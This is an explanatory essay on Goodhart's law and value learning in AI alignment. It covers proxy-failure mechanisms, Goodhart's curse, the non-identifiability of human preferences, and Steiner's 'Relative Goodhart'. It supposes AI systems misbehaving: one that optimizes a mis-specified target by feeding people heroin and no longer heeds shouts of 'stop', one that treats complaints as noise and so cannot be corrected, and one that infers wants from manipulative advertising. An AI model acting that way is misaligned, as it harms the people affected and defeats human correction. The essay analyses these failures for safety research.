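# Goodhart's law as optimization beyond the point where acceptable models of human values agree

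## Goodhart's law and the assumption of a true utility function

Goodhart's law is the observation that when people optimize hard for a measurable proxy for something they want, the proxy tends to stop tracking it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is liable to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

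Suppose scores on a school test of a hundred questions correlate well with how much pupils know, and a ministry decides to change its schools in whatever way raises the scores. The easiest way is to teach only the hundred answers, which raises scores but makes education worse. The test was a decent measure of what pupils knew until people began trying to raise the scores.

People who work on AI safety worry about Goodhart's law because they have to give machines objectives, and a capable machine can optimize an objective much harder than a ministry can. They commonly state the law in terms of U and V. U is the proxy, the measurable quantity that somebody optimizes in place of what they want. V is the person's true values, supposedly a single fixed utility function that gives every possible state of the world a number for how good it is. Goodhart's law is then the claim that optimizing U makes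 U and V diverge, even where they used to move together.

Writing the law this way assumes that V exists. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five posts from 2021, Charlie Steiner denies that humans have any such function and restates the law without one.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms in a December 2017 LessWrong post. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) then defined them more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who wants states of the world where V is high but can observe only U, and so accepts only states where U exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold means optimizing harder.

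Regressional Goodhart is the simplest of the four. The proxy equals the true value plus noise:

U = V + X

A state with a very high U probably has a high V, but it probably has a high X as well, since either one pushes U up. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances σ²(V) and σ²(X). Then the best guess for V, once U has come out at u, is

E[V | U = u] = u × σ²(V) / (σ²(V) + σ²(X))

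If the two variances are equal and a pupil scores 30 points above average, about 15 of those points probably come from knowledge and the rest from luck. Every imperfect proxy has this problem, but on its own it does little harm because expected V still rises with U. The top scorer is still the best pick, though probably less far above average in knowledge than in score.

That reassuring result depends on the bell curves. Some noise has heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. If a clerk occasionally types an extra digit into a mark sheet, the pupils at the very top of the list are there because of typing errors and know no more than anybody else. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that optimization stays useful while V has a heavier tail than the noise. As the noise's tail gets heavier relative to V's, optimization becomes useless and eventually harmful,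 with expected V falling as the threshold rises. However, a weakening correlation does not prove that optimization is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a "benign" case in which U carries less and less information about V among the top-scoring states, but V still climbs to its maximum.

Extremal Goodhart happens because worlds with an extreme U can be very different from the ordinary worlds in which the correlation between U and V was observed. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant's abstract example is a cloud of points in which U and V are positively correlated, restricted to a circle of radius r. If you draw a few points and keep the one with the highest U, its V will tend to be good too, but if you draw a vast number, the point you keep will be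 close to U = r, V = 0, where V is only average, because the circle's boundary now determines the result instead of the correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways this kind of failure can happen. The proxy may rest on a simplification that was accurate enough in the familiar range, or the relationship itself may change outside that range, as the one between wind speed and height does above the atmospheric boundary layer, the air nearest the ground.

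Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal failures, but causal Goodhart requires somebody to intervene. If a teacher with full control of the grade book raises everyone's marks, students don't learn any more than before, because the intervention changes the proxy (marks) without acting through the goal (learning). In a milder case, a teacher who drills general test-taking technique will raise scores on two different tests, and the score on one will probably then be a worse guide to the score on the other.

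Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own aims. If the ministry pays teachers by results, for example, a teacher who alters the grade book is gaming the ministry's measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include Campbell's law and the "cobra effect" in this category. Campbell's law, a similar principle from social science, is that the more weight officials put on a social indicator, the more other people corrupt it. The cobra effect is named after a possibly untrue story that the British in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them.

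Real cases usually mix the mechanisms. Teaching students the hundred answers is causal, because it raises their scores without improving their education, and it is also adversarial if the schools are deliberately gaming the test.

### Value learning

The natural response to a bad proxy is to look for a better one. Researchers in value learning want to build an AI that does this by inferring what people want from evidence about them, and then acts accordingly. Nate Soares of MIRI set out the problem in a technical report in January 2015. MIRI's announcement of the report, *New report* (2015), explains the motive: a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", but its program may fit its programmers' intentions poorly.

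Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a person's goals from their behaviour. This requires an assumption about how goals produce behaviour, and *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that the usual one is that people act effectively to get what they want. Other methods rely on feedback. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides the job into learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training the AI to optimize that function. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes how the company did this with GPT-3. Judging whether an answer is helpful or accurate takes a person time, so OpenAI trained a reward model, a network that scores outputs by predicting those judgments. The company acknowledged that the reward model was a proxy and that it had to be careful not to optimize it too much.

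These methods produce a score, but not necessarily an account of the values behind it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes rewards learned from human feedback because they generally have no explicit link to particular human values.

The boldest form of the project is ambitious value learning. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the aim as a utility function that captures "what humans care about" well enough that an AI optimizing it could make the world better for humans than they could themselves. Copying human behaviour would at best match human performance, so exceeding it means optimizing a learned function hard, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes.

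### Why the law seems to doom it

We can assume for now that a true utility function V exists. The AI has finite evidence and a fallible method, so the U it learns will differ from V somewhere. It then searches for the option with the highest U. Options score highly partly because they are good and partly because U overestimates their value. The more options the AI searches, the larger the overestimate for the top-scoring option is likely to be.

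Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, named this Goodhart's curse. Garrabrant's taxonomy grew out of it. An earlier version, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, starts from Yudkowsky's formulation and has three mechanisms. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Curse* gives a numerical example. Five actions are each worth $10, and the agent's estimates of them are off by about $2 (one standard deviation). Five more are each worth minus $20, with estimates off by about $100. None of the estimates is biased, yet an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten, because only the noisier estimates can come out very high. A more powerful AI searches more options and finds smaller flaws, so on this account greater capability makes the problem worse.

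Having the AI treat U as an estimate of V and keep improving it does not guarantee that U will converge on V, because somebody has to define a formal target, T, for U to estimate. With more evidence U converges on T, but any gap between T and V remains. In Yudkowsky's example, T refers in some particular way to human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's protests as informative and heeds them. Later it scans a brain in full detail and finds that T, as the programmers wrote it, is best satisfied by feeding people heroin. Shouts of "stop" no longer change its estimate, because it has nothing left to learn about T.

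If this is right, a value learner has to learn V almost exactly, and a small error may be no better than a large one once the optimization is strong enough. The same article acknowledges a gap in Yudkowsky's argument, which is that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions under which the curse applies. In the bell-curve case above, for instance, maximizing U is still the best way to get a high V.

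In *The reverse Goodhart problem* (2021), Stuart Armstrong takes any true utility function V and proxy U, and defines V′ = 2U − V, so that U lies exactly halfway between V and V′. Wherever optimizing U leaves V below U, it leaves V′ above U by the same amount. For a person whose true values were V′, the result would be better than the proxy indicated. One reply in the discussion was that a proxy chosen at random from those that correlated with the goal in the past will almost certainly not correlate with it near the optimum. The response was that V and V′ are equally hard to define, yet everybody assumes that human values behave like V. This response seems fair, because V and V′ are symmetric in the algebra, so the pessimism has to come from something people believe about V.

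### Steiner's restatement

Steiner has a doctorate in condensed matter physics and writes independently about value learning. In 2021 Steiner planned a post about AI designs that evade Goodhart's law, but decided that this framing led to "complete nonsense" and wrote the series to explain why. According to the dates in LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, an index of posts on the subject, the first four of the series' five parts appeared between 26 August and 2 November 2021. Steiner later rewrote the series and announced the new version on 20 August 2022, though the posts keep their 2021 dates. In the title, "reducing" Goodhart means both having less of it and explaining it in terms of something more basic.

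The objection is that humans have no true utility function V. Humans are physical systems, and inferring preferences from a physical system requires first choosing a model of it, which can reasonably be done in more than one way. The argument that value learning is doomed therefore compares the proxy U with something that doesn't exist. It is also a poor guide for designers, because the only remedy that follows from it is to find V.

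So Steiner compares U with other sets of inferred human values instead of with fixed true values. In this version of the law, pushing the world to be extremely good according to one interpretation of human values often makes it bad according to other interpretations. Steiner calls this version Relative Goodhart and the usual one Absolute Goodhart. In the comments on *Goodhart: Endgame*, the closing post, Steiner credits Armstrong with several of the main ideas, including that human preferences are under-defined and that this explains a less obvious part of what people call Goodhart's law.

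An early reader objected that the usual law never needed V to exist. The reader argued that the law is an impossibility result, and that such results are stronger when their assumptions are generous. If proxies fail even when there is a right answer, they can hardly do better when there is none. Steiner replied that the target was the naive picture in which one checks an AI's results against a person's actual utility function, and that the real question was how to talk about misalignment at all without a unique standard to judge by. The objection still has some force. Giving up V changes what a designer should look for, but it does not make the danger smaller, and Steiner does not claim that it does.

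Most familiar examples don't help us choose between the two versions. According to *Goodhart: Endgame*, these are mostly cases where people are wrong about what optimizing the proxy will lead to. In such cases, it does no harm to speak as if true values existed. The school test is one of them. Parents, teachers and the ministry may disagree about what education is for, but none of them wanted children who know a hundred answers and nothing else.

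## Why one person fits several models of their values

A heroin addict who would like to quit is a harder case than the school test. Suppose the addict buys heroin on 29 days out of 30, flushes the rest down the toilet on the thirtieth, and tells friends every week about hating the drug. One observer concludes that the addict wants heroin and talks about quitting to avoid arguments. Another concludes that the addict wants to be rid of it but keeps giving in to a craving. Steiner uses the reluctant addict to show that two people can agree on every recorded fact and still disagree about what somebody wants. The disagreement matters once an AI acts on either conclusion, because the first observer's AI would deliver the heroin and the second's would help the addict avoid it.

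### From a body to a set of values

An observer has to make several decisions to get from a physical human to a set of values. The original version of the series' opening post listed five, and the case of the addict complicates each of them.

A model of someone's values depends partly on which state of the environment the modeller considers. An addict may refuse heroin in a clinic and accept it in a flat above the dealer's. A reader of the post saw no great problem with this, since people could have one coherent set of preferences for each environment and another about which environment they would like to be in. Steiner replied that people are sometimes irrational even within a single environment. However many layers of preferences a model has, somebody still has to infer the bottom layer from inconsistent behaviour.

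The observer also has to decide which atoms belong to the person. Long use has changed the addict's nervous system, and those changes cause the craving. At the addict's request, a friend keeps the addict's bank card, which is part of how the addict avoids buying. It isn't obvious that the altered nerve cells should count as part of the person and the arrangement with the friend should not.

Models of a person's values can also differ in how they infer those values. The addict's purchases suggest that he wants heroin and his conversation suggests the opposite, and using either kind of evidence takes a theory of how he thinks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies games played with a partner, separates how much a player values each outcome from how much the player values each action, given what the partner may do and how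 many rounds remain. Changing the assumptions about planning or about the partner changes the values of the actions, even though the preferences stay the same. A single move can therefore fit different preferences. A player who shares money might be generous, or might be selfish and expect a stingy move to provoke retaliation.

If an addict hands over a bank card on Monday and demands it back on Tuesday, an observer needs some way to resolve the conflict. The observer could follow Monday's choice, follow Tuesday's, or compromise between them. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that model people's errors assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed over time, so they can't account for someone who is changing.

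Finally, the observer has to extrapolate, for example to predict whether the addict would want a drug with the same high and no risk of dependence or overdose. That depends on whether the addict objects to the high itself or only to its consequences, and a person who has never had the option may have left no evidence either way.

Steiner holds that no single way of making these decisions is privileged, and that different ways can give very different results. Addiction is a vivid example, but there are many in ordinary life, and Steiner uses driving. One interpretation is that the driver really wants to survive and drives by mistake, because everyone around them drives and people have a poor feel for statistics. Another is that the driver's sense of the risk is roughly right and their goal is more complicated than survival. To model the driver as more rational, the observer has to attribute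 a different goal to them.

### What behaviour leaves open

More than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, proposed choosing the reward function under which the expert's behaviour beat every alternative by a margin. This rule assumes that the person behaves optimally.

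Later researchers mostly switched to a model that allows for mistakes. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the utility the person expects from c, and β measures how rational they are, from zero (choosing at random) to infinity (always choosing the best option). The addict's odds of buying are 29 to 1, so exp(β × difference in utility) = 29, and the difference in utility is about 3.4/β in favour of heroin, which is positive for every positive β. Under this model, people prefer whatever they do more than half the time, so the day the addict flushed the heroin down the toilet counts as a slip. Mistakes in this model are random, whereas real people repeatedly make mistakes in the same direction.

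Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an AI could infer if it assumed nothing about how rational a person is. They split the person into two parts. A reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. A planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. Let π be the person's policy, a complete list of what they do in each situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if

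p(R) = π

The set-up makes the AI's task easier by assuming it already knows π and the environment perfectly. It can predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing more by watching. It only has to recover R.

A person's behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that outputs π when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π.

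Researchers already knew of some milder ambiguities. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, is harmless because it doesn't change the person's ranking of outcomes. Other ambiguities disappear if you watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. But this ambiguity comes from not knowing how rational the agent is, so watching it in more environments doesn't necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann also adapt an earlier theorem to show how bad a wrong guess can be. Whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the person makes its loss at least half as bad as the worst loss possible.

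Three of the pairs that fit are especially easy to construct. Suppose the addict always buys heroin when alone and never when a sister is visiting. Each row below reproduces that behaviour exactly.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the addict |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs the observed behaviour | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts by rote |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the addict does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake |
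| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the addict does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do anything else, and fails every time |

An AI that maximized the first reward function would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Maximizing the second, it would keep the addict buying heroin when alone and abstaining when the sister came. Maximizing the third, it would try to stop both. No sensible person would describe the addict in any of these ways.

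### Why simplicity does not help

The usual way to avoid a result like this is Occam's razor. Many absurd theories fit any set of data, and scientists reject them by preferring simpler theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. They show that the absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the data can be.

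Take any pair (p, R) that fits the person, sensible or not, and the shortest program that generates it. Applying p to R gives π. Now build a planner that ignores its input and outputs π, which they write p_π, and attach a reward function that is zero everywhere. Each of these steps needs only a short, fixed piece of extra code. If c is the total length of the extra code, then

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

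This holds for every pair that fits, including the simplest, so the pair in the table's top row is at most c longer than the simplest pair. The same argument works for the other two rows.

A similar trick reverses a sensible pair. Suppose p and R together describe the addict well. We can replace R with −R, so that the addict wants the opposite of everything they really want, and replace p with a planner that flips the sign of any reward function before using it. The new pair describes a person who hates everything we would say they love and is perfectly wrong about how to get what they want. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the new pair needs only the extra code for those two signs.

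The measure depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could have a one-character command for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim the result only for languages in which these basic operations are short. They also show that including running time in the measure doesn't change the result, at least if planners can read the code of a reward function. One suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not others that spread the complexity more evenly.

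The other half of their case is weaker. They conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complicated than the absurd ones. A sensible account has to quantify a person's biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong that effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to specify what counts as rational where people disagree. Psychologists have found such disagreements between Americans and Indians, between people in the same experiment, and within one person before and after hearing an argument.

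A critic objected that this proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and that division has absurd versions too, such as an empty void plus a law that everything that has ever happened then happens. Yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics. The critic added that a complicated account of a person may still be the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour, in which case Occam's razor would select it. Armstrong conceded that the argument about the absurd pairs has much stronger formal support than the conjecture, and that two bits of information would exclude all three. But slightly less absurd pairs would take their place, and excluding those too would more or less mean writing in the sensible answer by hand.

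The critic is probably right about the conjecture, but the objection doesn't rule out the reversed pair. Suppose the minus signs add ten bits to the reversed account, and each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability. The reversed account then starts at odds of about 1 to 1,000 and stays there, because no behaviour could ever count against it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if general relativity had a rival theory that made identical predictions, we could use either one, so their relative probability would make no practical difference. With preferences, the relative probability matters a great deal, because an AI that maximizes R and an AI that maximizes −R would do opposite things.

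### Looking inside the head

The theorem is about behaviour, so perhaps an AI should also examine the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which only four tens would beat. Bob probably doesn't have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win big, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

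If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version estimates Bob's hand from the cards and calls if Alice's chance of winning is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if her chance is below a half. Reading the code seems to settle the matter only because we trust that a variable labelled as Alice's chance of winning represents that chance. Neurons have no labels, so somebody has to decide what the activity in a brain stands for, which takes the same kind of interpretation.

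In practice we would watch Alice play other hands, especially ones where she knew Bob's cards, and soon find out. People make judgements like this all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone.

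A machine might pick up many of them from human writing. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalls worrying around 2015 that a robot sent to clean a room would clear away a carefully built house of cards. Dragan, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, no longer has that worry, because the company's Gemini model has learned that the owner probably cares about it. But in another of Dragan's examples, a model was asked whether it would make people merely believe they were happy if really improving their lives was too costly. It said no when it had to explain its answer, because the happiness would be fake, but yes when asked only for a yes or no. The models of 2024 had evidently learned a lot of human common sense about what people want, but the wording of a question could affect which part of it they used.

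### What makes a model acceptable

If behaviour fits everything from the sensible account to its exact reverse, we need a further standard for which models are worth considering. Steiner starts with how well a model predicts behaviour. A person has a competent preference if treating them as an agent with that preference reliably predicts what they do in many contexts, without making the description much longer. For example, someone competently prefers two bananas to one if they take two at breakfast, after lunch and when a friend is watching. But if their answer changes with the phrasing of the question or with which arguments they heard first, and assuming the preference doesn't help explain anything else about them, then the preference is incompetent, even if they sincerely report it.

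Steiner suggests scoring a model by the bits of prediction it gains minus the bits needed to describe it. Suppose that without the banana preference we could only guess the person's choices by tossing a coin. If the preference lets us predict each choice with 90% confidence, and we are right 90% of the time, we gain about half a bit per choice, or 53 bits over a hundred choices. If describing the preference takes 20 bits, we should include it. If our confidence and accuracy were both only 55%, we would gain less than one bit over a hundred choices and should leave it out.

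A preference in this sense is a small regularity. Steiner compares it to the ideal gas law, which predicts the behaviour of many gases over a limited range of conditions but is not a complete theory of matter. The person need not care deeply about it, because people can be very consistent about trivial things and confused about what matters most to them. They also need not get what they want. Steiner considers the objection that a model in which someone prefers two bananas except when they are given one would predict even better, and answers that wanting two can still better explain how the person has reacted to a lifetime of single bananas.

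Prediction minus complexity can't be the whole standard, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it. All the pairs that fit a person predict equally well, so complexity breaks the tie, and the absurd pairs are very simple. Steiner therefore also requires a model to be agent-shaped, meaning that it describes the person as something like a fallible agent with beliefs and desires. Without this requirement, an AI might settle on a complete physical description of the person and conclude that they want to obey the laws of physics. Or it might conclude that they wanted whatever they did, which is the middle row of the table.

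An agent-shaped model should also have human limitations. Some sequence of physically possible movements would presumably cure cancer, and nobody has carried it out, but we don't conclude that everybody wants cancer to continue. Steiner calls the definition of "agent-shaped" somewhat magical, meaning that it should be possible to give one but nobody yet knows how. *Goodhart: Endgame* lists finding agent-shaped models inside an AI's larger model of the world as an unsolved problem. This gap is serious because we rely on the requirement to exclude absurd accounts of what people want.

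### Conflicts, and preferences about preferences

Even a good set of competent preferences will contain conflicts. Someone may competently want both to eat bacon and to stay slim. Every possible future violates some competent preference, so an AI can't follow a rule of never violating one.

Often, however, the evidence strongly favors one model. Steiner tells of trainers who gave their dolphins a fish for each piece of rubbish they brought out of the pool. The dolphins learned to hoard rubbish, tear it up and hand it over a scrap at a time. We predict the trainers far better by supposing that they wanted a clean pool and failed to foresee what the dolphins would do than by supposing that they wanted the pool full of small scraps that their rewards produced. Steiner calls this a one-sided competent preference, and it explains why most familiar examples of Goodhart's law seem clear. The reluctant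 addict's preferences are not one-sided, because a desire for heroin predicts the purchases, while a desire to quit predicts the flushing and the actions with the bank card.

Most people would say that the addict's craving shouldn't count, or should count for less, and the addict may well agree. Such a judgment about one's own craving is a meta-preference, a preference about how one's preferences should be inferred, weighed or extended. People express meta-preferences whenever they call one of their own habits a bias or an addiction instead of something they really want. Somebody who likes both sugar and dancing will generally not want an AI to arrange for them to stay at home eating sugar forever, even if they prefer sugar in every individual comparison.

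Meta-preferences also explain some failures that are hard to describe otherwise. If an AI broke every close moral tie by choosing whichever option led to more paperclips, each decision would be defensible, since the considerations were balanced, but almost everybody would object to how the AI reached it. Likewise, most people would object to an AI that treated them purely as a mechanism for pressing a "like" button, however well it predicted the presses.

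An acceptable model fits the evidence and treats the person in a way they would endorse. Boltzmann rationality has trouble meeting the second condition, because people don't think of their mistakes as random noise that gets exponentially rarer as the stakes rise. The two conditions don't single out one model, because meta-preferences are as incomplete as other preferences. They cover only some features of a model, and they can conflict. An addict who wants to quit may be undecided about whether the pleasure of the drug has any value, so a model that gives it some value and a model that gives it none could both be acceptable.

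The standard also makes prediction less important than it first appeared. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts its view with that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we attribute beliefs and desires to things to predict them better. The "preference stance" is instead meant to find out what people want so that we can satisfy it. Competence is a standard based on prediction, like Dennett's, and meta-preferences settle much of what it leaves open about a person's values.

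### The circularity

To judge which models of a person are acceptable, an AI needs to know the person's meta-preferences. But to learn those from what the person says and does, it already needs a model of the person, and it then has to judge whether that model is acceptable.

*Goodhart: Endgame* acknowledges that the standard is self-referential and treats this as acceptable. In Steiner's view, people can want an AI to reason about them in a particular way with "no deep justification needed". A neutral starting point is also impossible. An AI that sets out to learn human values has already picked humans, rather than, say, evolution, as the thing whose values it should learn, and that choice is itself like a meta-preference. Where the AI ends up will depend partly on where it starts. Steiner accepts that this can cause trouble and that researchers need to understand the process better, but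 regards some of this dependence as unavoidable.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the method has no foundation. People learn how their friends want to be understood in a similar way, starting with rough assumptions and accepting correction. But some starting points clearly don't lead anywhere good. If an AI starts with the model in the middle row of the table, in which people want exactly what they do, and the addict complains, "You've misunderstood me, I don't want this", the AI will classify the complaint as one more thing the addict wanted to say, so the complaint can't correct the model. The circularity is therefore harmless only if the AI starts with a model in which people can be mistaken in what they do and can provide information by saying so. *Goodhart: Endgame* leaves open how simple that starting point could be.

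People's values are harder to infer when an AI can change their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they really like the products. One account that fits the sales figures is that the customers are rational and want the products. Another is that their wants haven't changed and the advertisements have overridden them. Most people would want an AI to use the second account, but the sales figures give no reason to prefer it.

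### Hard to find, or not there at all?

None of this proves that true values don't exist, a point made in the comments on the opening post by the reader who defended the usual law as an impossibility result. No simple model with beliefs and desires will predict a human perfectly, so in a trivial sense no such model is true, but that is uncontroversial. The interesting claim would be that no such model comes close to being good enough. The reader thought Steiner's five choices did nothing to support that claim, because they showed only that a good model would be hard to find or define.

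Steiner replied that the post was criticizing the naive picture of humans as having a utility function. This confused the reader, because Steiner seemed to be calling the picture wrong while arguing only that it was too difficult to use. Steiner agreed that the post needed to state its claim more clearly, and the rewritten version replaces the list with two examples.

The reader was right about the list, because there can be a correct way to make five difficult choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a stronger argument. Ordinary difficulty shrinks as evidence accumulates, but the difficulty in the theorem remains even for an AI that knows everything a person would ever do. Still, a believer in true values can reply that one of the fitting pairs is correct and that behaviour can't reveal which. In a later discussion, another commenter said roughly this and added that the theorem ignores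 what we know about brains and evolution. Steiner replied that you can infer what humans want from the fact that they evolved only if you already know what evolved creatures tend to want, and that finding this out takes the same interpretive choices. Evidence from the brain has the same problem, since Alice's neurons are unlabelled.

Psychology offers better support for non-existence. Tan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, so preferences are not basic facts about them. If so, a person may not yet have an answer to a question they have never considered. Asking the addict about the risk-free drug might then create a preference instead of uncovering one. This makes a complete utility function over every possible state of the world very implausible, though there are still plenty of ordinary facts about what people want.

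There can be a fact about whether an AI is aligned with a person even if there is no fact about what that person wants overall. The dolphin trainers, for example, did not want a pool full of shredded rubbish, whether or not they had a definite preference about every possible pool. So the alignment problem doesn't disappear, as the same commenter worried it would.

The impossibility argument works well as a warning, but it assumes that taking V away can only make the task harder, which is less clear. An AI has to find one exact point if there is a single true V, but not if several models are acceptable. *Goodhart: Endgame* describes the new target as a "fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us", which should be easier to hit. Whether hitting it is good enough depends on how much the models inside the blob still agree once an AI has optimized hard for one of them.

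## How optimization drives acceptable models apart

Suppose an AI learns what somebody wants from their reports about their own life, including how they feel about time off work. So far they have had between zero and five extra days off a year, and they have liked every one. If x is the number of extra days, both of these models fit what they have told the AI:

A(x) = x

B(x) = x − x²/100

In model A, every extra day is worth the same. In model B, each extra day is worth slightly less than the one before, perhaps because the person also likes having colleagues and something to do. For up to five days, the models differ by at most 0.25, or about a quarter of one day's value. If the person's reports are typically off by a whole day's value, a few reports aren't enough to detect a gap that small. It would take about 64 reports, all from years with exactly five extra days, for the gap to be twice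 the standard error of their average.

An AI that can hand out only five days can safely use either model, but the choice of model matters much more if the AI controls the whole working year.

| Extra days off | Value in model A | Value in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 150 | 150 | −75 |

An AI that maximizes A will give the person as many extra days as it can. B peaks at 50 extra days and falls with each day after that. Under B, 100 extra days are no better than none, and 150 are much worse. The AI can reach this outcome without misreading any evidence.

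A closer fit to the evidence wouldn't necessarily help. A third model, C(x) = x − x³/2500, is only 0.05 away from A at five days, five times closer than B. But C falls to zero at 50 days, where B peaks.

### Replacing true values with other models

Steiner gets Relative Goodhart from the usual law by putting one model of a person's values in place of the proxy and the other models in place of the true values, above all the models that seem obvious to people when they reason in words. The days off are an example of this law, and that example didn't depend on how many days the person truly wanted. Such failures probably feel like failures against true values because people judge an AI's results by thinking and talking about them in words, and some models then come to mind so easily that a conflict with them feels like a conflict with the truth.

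Steiner makes the same substitution in the original definitions of Garrabrant's four mechanisms, which gives four ways for one model to diverge from the others.

In the usual regressional case, the proxy is the true value plus noise. Now let S be the part of a rating that the acceptable models share, and D the part peculiar to model A:

A = S + D

The other models share only S with A. If S and D behave like knowledge and luck in the school test, an option that scores 30 under A will score about 15 under another model built in the same way, and an option that scores 30 under that model will score about 15 under A. In the usual version, one of the two scores was the true value and the other contained an error, but here both models are equally acceptable, so D is only a disagreement between them.

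Steiner adds that selection favours the options on which the models vary most. Suppose an AI has 1,000 familiar options and 1,000 strange ones. S and D average zero in both groups. S has a standard deviation of 1 in both, but D has a standard deviation of 1 for the familiar options and 10 for the strange ones. The best familiar option will get about 4.6 from model A and the best strange one about 33, so the AI will almost always pick a strange one. Another model with the same spread will give that pick only about 0.3 on average, compared with 2.3 for the familiar option the AI passed over. It is almost as likely to rate the pick below zero as above. This happens even though the AI isn't looking for disagreement, and it is the same effect as in Goodhart's curse, with disagreement in place of error.

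The models' ratings usually differ most in unfamiliar situations, just as curves fitted to the same points lie close together near those points but can diverge widely far from them. In the restated version of extremal Goodhart, small differences between the models can likewise become large in extreme worlds, as x²/100 does. Steiner regards the regressional and extremal mechanisms as simplifications of the same mathematics, with the regressional one assuming better-behaved noise. But they can differ in how much harm they do. If the ratings are only spread out, the other models rate the option the AI picks as roughly neutral on average. In the days-off example, however, B falls steadily as A rises beyond 50 days, so more optimization keeps making things worse according to B.

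Causal Goodhart can occur when what one model values normally causes what another model values. For example, seeing friends usually makes a person feel less lonely. In one model the person values their friends' company, and in another they value not feeling lonely. Both models predict the same evenings out, but a pill that removed loneliness would satisfy only the second. Steiner mentions a related problem with models at different levels of detail. A coarse model might record an evening as "went dancing" while a finer one records each sensation. An AI could change many of the sensations, for example by numbing the dancer's feet, and the coarse model would still record "went dancing".

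Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent who knows which model the AI is using. If a shopping assistant infers what people want from their purchases, a manufacturer has a reason to make a snack that people can't stop buying. A model based on purchases will rate the snack highly, but one that also includes shoppers' complaints may not.

Steiner admits that replacing true values with other models may seem boring, but considers it a huge opportunity. Anyone who has models A and B can work out how B rates the plan that A rates highest, which can't be done with V because nobody can look it up. This certainly works for the days off, where both models rate the same quantity in the same units. It is harder for realistic models, which may divide up the world differently and have no common scale. *Goodhart: Endgame* lists comparing preferences across such models as an unsolved problem.

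### The domain of validity

Steiner gives two ways to define the domain of validity, the range of situations in which we can trust what a model implies about somebody's preferences. The simpler way is to attach a limit to the model, as a textbook might warn readers not to use Newtonian mechanics above a tenth of the speed of light. The other way is to compare many models and define the domain as the region where they broadly agree. We should trust the models less as they agree less.

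The textbook's warning summarizes such a comparison. At a tenth of the speed of light, Newton's formula for momentum differs from Einstein's by about half a percent. At nine-tenths, Einstein's result is 2.3 times as large as Newton's. Physicists know that Einstein's formula is more accurate, so they can switch to it at high speeds. If Steiner is right about human values, there may not be a more accurate model to switch to when models of a person diverge.

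A situation is outside the domain if acceptable models disagree about what the person wants in it, even if they make the same predictions. For example, two acceptable models of the reluctant addict might both favour helping the addict quit but disagree about supplying the risk-free drug, even if both predicted that the addict would take it.

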